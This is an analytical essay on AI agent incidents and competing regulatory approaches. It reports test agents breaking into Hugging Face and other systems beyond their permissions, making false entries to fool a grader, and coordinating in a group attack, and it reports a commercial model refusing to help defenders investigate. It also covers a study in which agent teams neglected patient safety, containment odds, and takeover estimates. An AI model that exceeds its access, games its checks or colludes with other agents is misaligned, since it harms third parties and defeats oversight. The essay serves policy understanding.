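Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, told Mounk that the Hugging Face attack was "a total failure of the test environment", and blamed incompetence and negligence. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, which Kaplan compared to cutting a car's brake line to see what happens. He objected to how badly OpenAI designed and ran the test, not to testing without the safeguards.

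An essay in the Breakthrough Journal takes a similar view. Its two writers, who have long criticized predictions of environmental doom, point out that OpenAI's training had rewarded undetected cheating. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, an almost unlimited computing budget and a poorly secured environment. The writers say the agents used methods that human hackers have used for decades, and they see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition.

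OpenAI's own account gives this reading considerable support. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security system alerted staff to similar behaviour, and they advised there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over an internal system. It made some fixes and resumed its hacking tests two days later.

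But weaker agents would not have got far in the same badly guarded environment. These agents found several previously unknown security flaws. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group also achieved results that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have, partly because some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own task. Their investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough, so it can't settle Kaplan's charge of negligence.

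The attack needed both capability and access. Hugging Face would have been safe if OpenAI had given the test to language models from 2022, or if it had run the July agents on computers with no connection to anything else. OpenAI had connected the agents to a software library because some of their work required it, which is the usual reason for giving an AI access.

For regulators, a more useful question is whether people can keep controlling access as models improve. Suppose a company puts three barriers between its agents and the internet, and an agent has a 10 percent chance of getting past each. Its chance of getting past all three is one in a thousand. If 1,200 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

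1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 0.70, or 70 percent

A fourth barrier of the same kind reduces this to about 11 percent. But if the next model has a 20 percent chance at each barrier, the chance that at least one agent gets past all four is:

1 − (1 − 0.2^4)^1,200 ≈ 0.85, or 85 percent

The inputs are invented, and the attempts are not fully independent because copies of one model tend to fail in the same places. Still, the example shows how security that is enough for one model may not be enough for the next. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect more incidents of this kind as agents improve, even with better security.

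Danger also depends on what an agent is inclined to do. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells to the public. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. After the attack, OpenAI ran the same test on models with the software and instructions that customers get. In early experiments, the rate at which they broke into other systems fell more than a hundredfold. The instructions can't have made the models less intelligent, though the software may have limited what they could do as well as what they tried to do.

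The agents' inclinations alarmed Cotra (2026) most. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* gives her personal view rather than METR's. She had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately, but she found hundreds assigning one another work and pressing others to make sacrifices for the group. In about 7 percent of the records she and her colleagues examined, agents had made false entries to test ways of fooling the grader. Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027.

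Nobody knows the full distance to a takeover, so "more than 50%" is an impression rather than a measurement. The agents were trying to deceive a grading program and made little effort to hide from people. Cotra thinks they could easily have hidden from people, but this incident doesn't test that.

Her evidence does bear on a gap in Karnofsky's argument, which works only if copies of an AI cooperate. Copies did cooperate in July, when more than 90 percent of the 533 agents using the message board quickly joined the growing attack. But most were copies of a single model that OpenAI had trained to collaborate, and all were trying to beat the same grader. AIs from rival companies, with different tasks, might not work together so readily.

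The Medicare breach partly fits the view that these incidents are ordinary failures, because the portal was an old system that the government now wants to replace. It fits less well with the Breakthrough Journal essay's claim that every high-profile incident involved a model in a setting designed to test its limits, because the Medicare agent was looking up statistics, the kind of work people give agents every day.

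### The same model alone and in a team

A company can make AI more or less safe without changing the model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same Anthropic model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

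No program could do both. The test used the records of 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least:

27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient

A budget of $1,000 per patient pays for only 14 treatments, and a program that kept to it would miss at least half the cases. So the agents had to choose between saving money and saving lives.

Teams of agents put much less weight on saving lives than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a team than for a single agent, or 16 to 17 more missed cases out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 points or less for the two weakest. But Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model on a different task, and Srinivasan and colleagues found no clear overall trend between capability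 and the size of the gap.

Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent wrote one part of the program and often left it to others to check whether the whole thing was safe. Agents that noticed a problem tended to ignore it or explain it away. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. Appointing one agent as safety lead for the whole program worked better, though unevenly on the sepsis task. On that task, only combining a safety lead with a written safety specification worked reliably.

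So a company that tests one agent may learn little about how a team of the same agents will behave, which makes it harder to judge a model's danger from its capability alone. But this doesn't support simply restricting access either, because the safety lead had explicit authority to change any file in the project. The Hugging Face agents did harm by going beyond their assigned tasks, whereas these teams failed by keeping too closely to theirs. A rule that confines every agent to its own job could prevent the first kind of failure and cause more of the second.

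### What each view would regulate

Company safety frameworks mostly use capability thresholds. A company lists dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests each new model for them. If a model reaches a set threshold, the company adds protections. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic tightened security and use restrictions for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

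Capability thresholds make sense if the danger depends mainly on what a model can do. If it depends more on access, they won't cover a mediocre model that somebody has put in charge of a power station. They can also apply too late. OpenAI runs hacking tests partly to find out what safeguards a model needs before release, and the Hugging Face attack happened during those tests. Safeguards on commercial models can also hinder defenders. Kaplan says OpenAI's software refused to help when Hugging Face tried to use it to investigate the attack.

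Some people who fear superintelligence want to halt AI development before anyone builds it. *Legislation to control AI is promising* (Kyler, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had established safeguards. A halt would act before the danger exists, which is a great advantage if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that people could not control a superintelligence. If they are wrong, it would delay whatever better AI would have done for medicine and science. Either way, it would leave today's models in use, which can already break into other companies' systems. It would also have to hold in every country that could build advanced AI, which Smith doubts is possible.

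Luuk argues that limiting intelligence is either too late or unnecessary. If an AI is improving very fast, nobody can restrain it in time. If it is improving slowly, there is also time to limit its access instead. This is a good argument against trying to weaken an AI that is already running. It is less convincing against a halt, which would apply before anyone had trained the AI. Having time to limit access also does not guarantee that the limits will hold.

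Luuk would rather restrict what AI can reach and do. By default, companies would let models only give advice, and would require explicit approval before a model acted on its own. For the most dangerous actions, two people might have to agree, or someone might have to turn a physical key. Organisations would also keep critical knowledge in separate places and bring back deliberate delays. These measures would apply to weak and strong AI alike, which is an advantage if the danger comes mainly from access.

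Luuk accepts that limits on access would be futile if every complex system had a flaw that led to its most important controls and a superintelligent AI were sure to find it. People could then rely only on the AI having good goals. Luuk doesn't accept this premise, because the AI would also need the means to exploit the flaw before anyone reacted, which depends on how people have built the particular system. But Luuk admits that this protection is weakest where everything is digital, as with automatic money transfers, and that companies have commercial reasons to remove approval steps. Limits on what an AI may take also do little about gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over control willingly.

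Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm, including unforeseen harm. In their 2025 essay, they argue that restricting advanced AI to a few companies can make society more fragile, because one failure could then affect everyone. They would put more effort into strengthening defences, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

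Australia has chosen a version of this approach and plans to introduce the law in 2027. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, companies will have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and a new regulator will have the power to impose significant penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that they can currently choose whether to do so.

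Reporting matters because a penalty deters a company only if somebody finds out what happened. Suppose the authorities learn about one incident in ten, and the company pays for exactly the harm that incident caused. On average, it pays for a tenth of the harm it does. The company would have a full reason to be careful only if the penalty were ten times the harm or the authorities learned about all ten incidents.

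Resilience is the best of these policies if AI causes many small accidents, because people learn from each one how to prevent the next, but it is the worst if society can't recover from the first serious failure. For example, if an AI took over the government, there would be no courts to fine its developer.

### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals in the US Congress in December 2026 for regulating the most advanced AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

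| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would test models | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main condition for release | The model meets government safety standards | The government approves the model | No binding federal safety standards, though the government could block a model |
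| Limits on how fast capability grows | The government could require them | None | None |

A release licence like the one in the MONITOR Act would not have covered the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never meant to release it. The SAFE AI Act would also cover models that a company uses only internally. But the agents attacked during a test, so the government's evaluators would need a more secure test environment than OpenAI's.

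The SAFE AI Act combines several policies that the different camps prefer. It would set safety standards for models and let the government require human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which fits what happened to Hugging Face. A lawmaker can therefore support the bill without deciding whether capability or access is the greater danger.

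The bill's main weakness is timing. The government's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. If models improved by 14 points a year on Epoch's index, they would gain 21 points in that time, almost as much as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

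Anthropic has proposed a much higher bar for government action. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), its draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and a federal judge would have to agree. No incident that the companies had disclosed by November 2026 had caused harm close to that scale. The government would therefore have to rely on predictions of what a model might do, and Cotra and Kaplan would give a judge very different predictions.

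It is far from certain that any of these bills will become law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that could slow the industry and has encouraged companies to police themselves. In September he and the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord that relies largely on voluntary measures such as safety audits. Audits may also become less informative. Nat Purser, whose organisation wants to make audits compulsory, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is harder to understand why they do what they do.

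### Whether talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms

Some critics think the debate about superintelligence is itself harmful. The Breakthrough Journal essay argues that stories about rogue, superintelligent agents have "diverted time and attention from the far more obvious risks" of people misusing AI. Kaplan accuses those responsible for the Hugging Face attack of "diverting attention from their own culpability" by letting the public believe that the agents escaped.

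The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the first complaint in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Overall, participants were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

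This is good evidence against the idea that worry about one danger automatically pushes out worry about another. It is much weaker evidence about funding and legislation, because people can worry about two dangers at once, but foundations have limited money and congressional committees have limited time for hearings. The participants also read only a few headlines rather than years of coverage, and probably few of them made decisions about research funding or laws. Testing Kaplan's accusation would require a different experiment that measures whether people blame a company less after reading that its agents "escaped".

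The complaint is weakest where the same work addresses both kinds of danger. A test that shows a model can break into computers is useful whether the worry is a criminal directing the model or the model acting alone. Two of the three dangers in Anthropic's draft bill, biological weapons and cyberattacks, are also standard examples of misuse. Job losses, discrimination and data centres' electricity use have much less in common with superintelligence, so they are more likely to compete with it for lawmakers' time.

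There is little sign so far that Congress is neglecting AI's other harms to focus on advanced models. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects bills on data centres, workers' welfare and civil rights as well as on the safety of advanced models. In November 2026 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from costs that data centres create. At least one campaigner also treats the two concerns as compatible. Kyler's column on catastrophic AI risk opens with what data centres do to the environment and public health.

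Nobody can observe what Congress would have done if superintelligence had never come up. Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing hearings, staff and grants on each subject before and after the alarm of 2026, but they would have to account for changes in AI over the same period. More hearings on rogue agents might mean that lawmakers were distracted, or that they were responding to agents that had started breaking into government websites.
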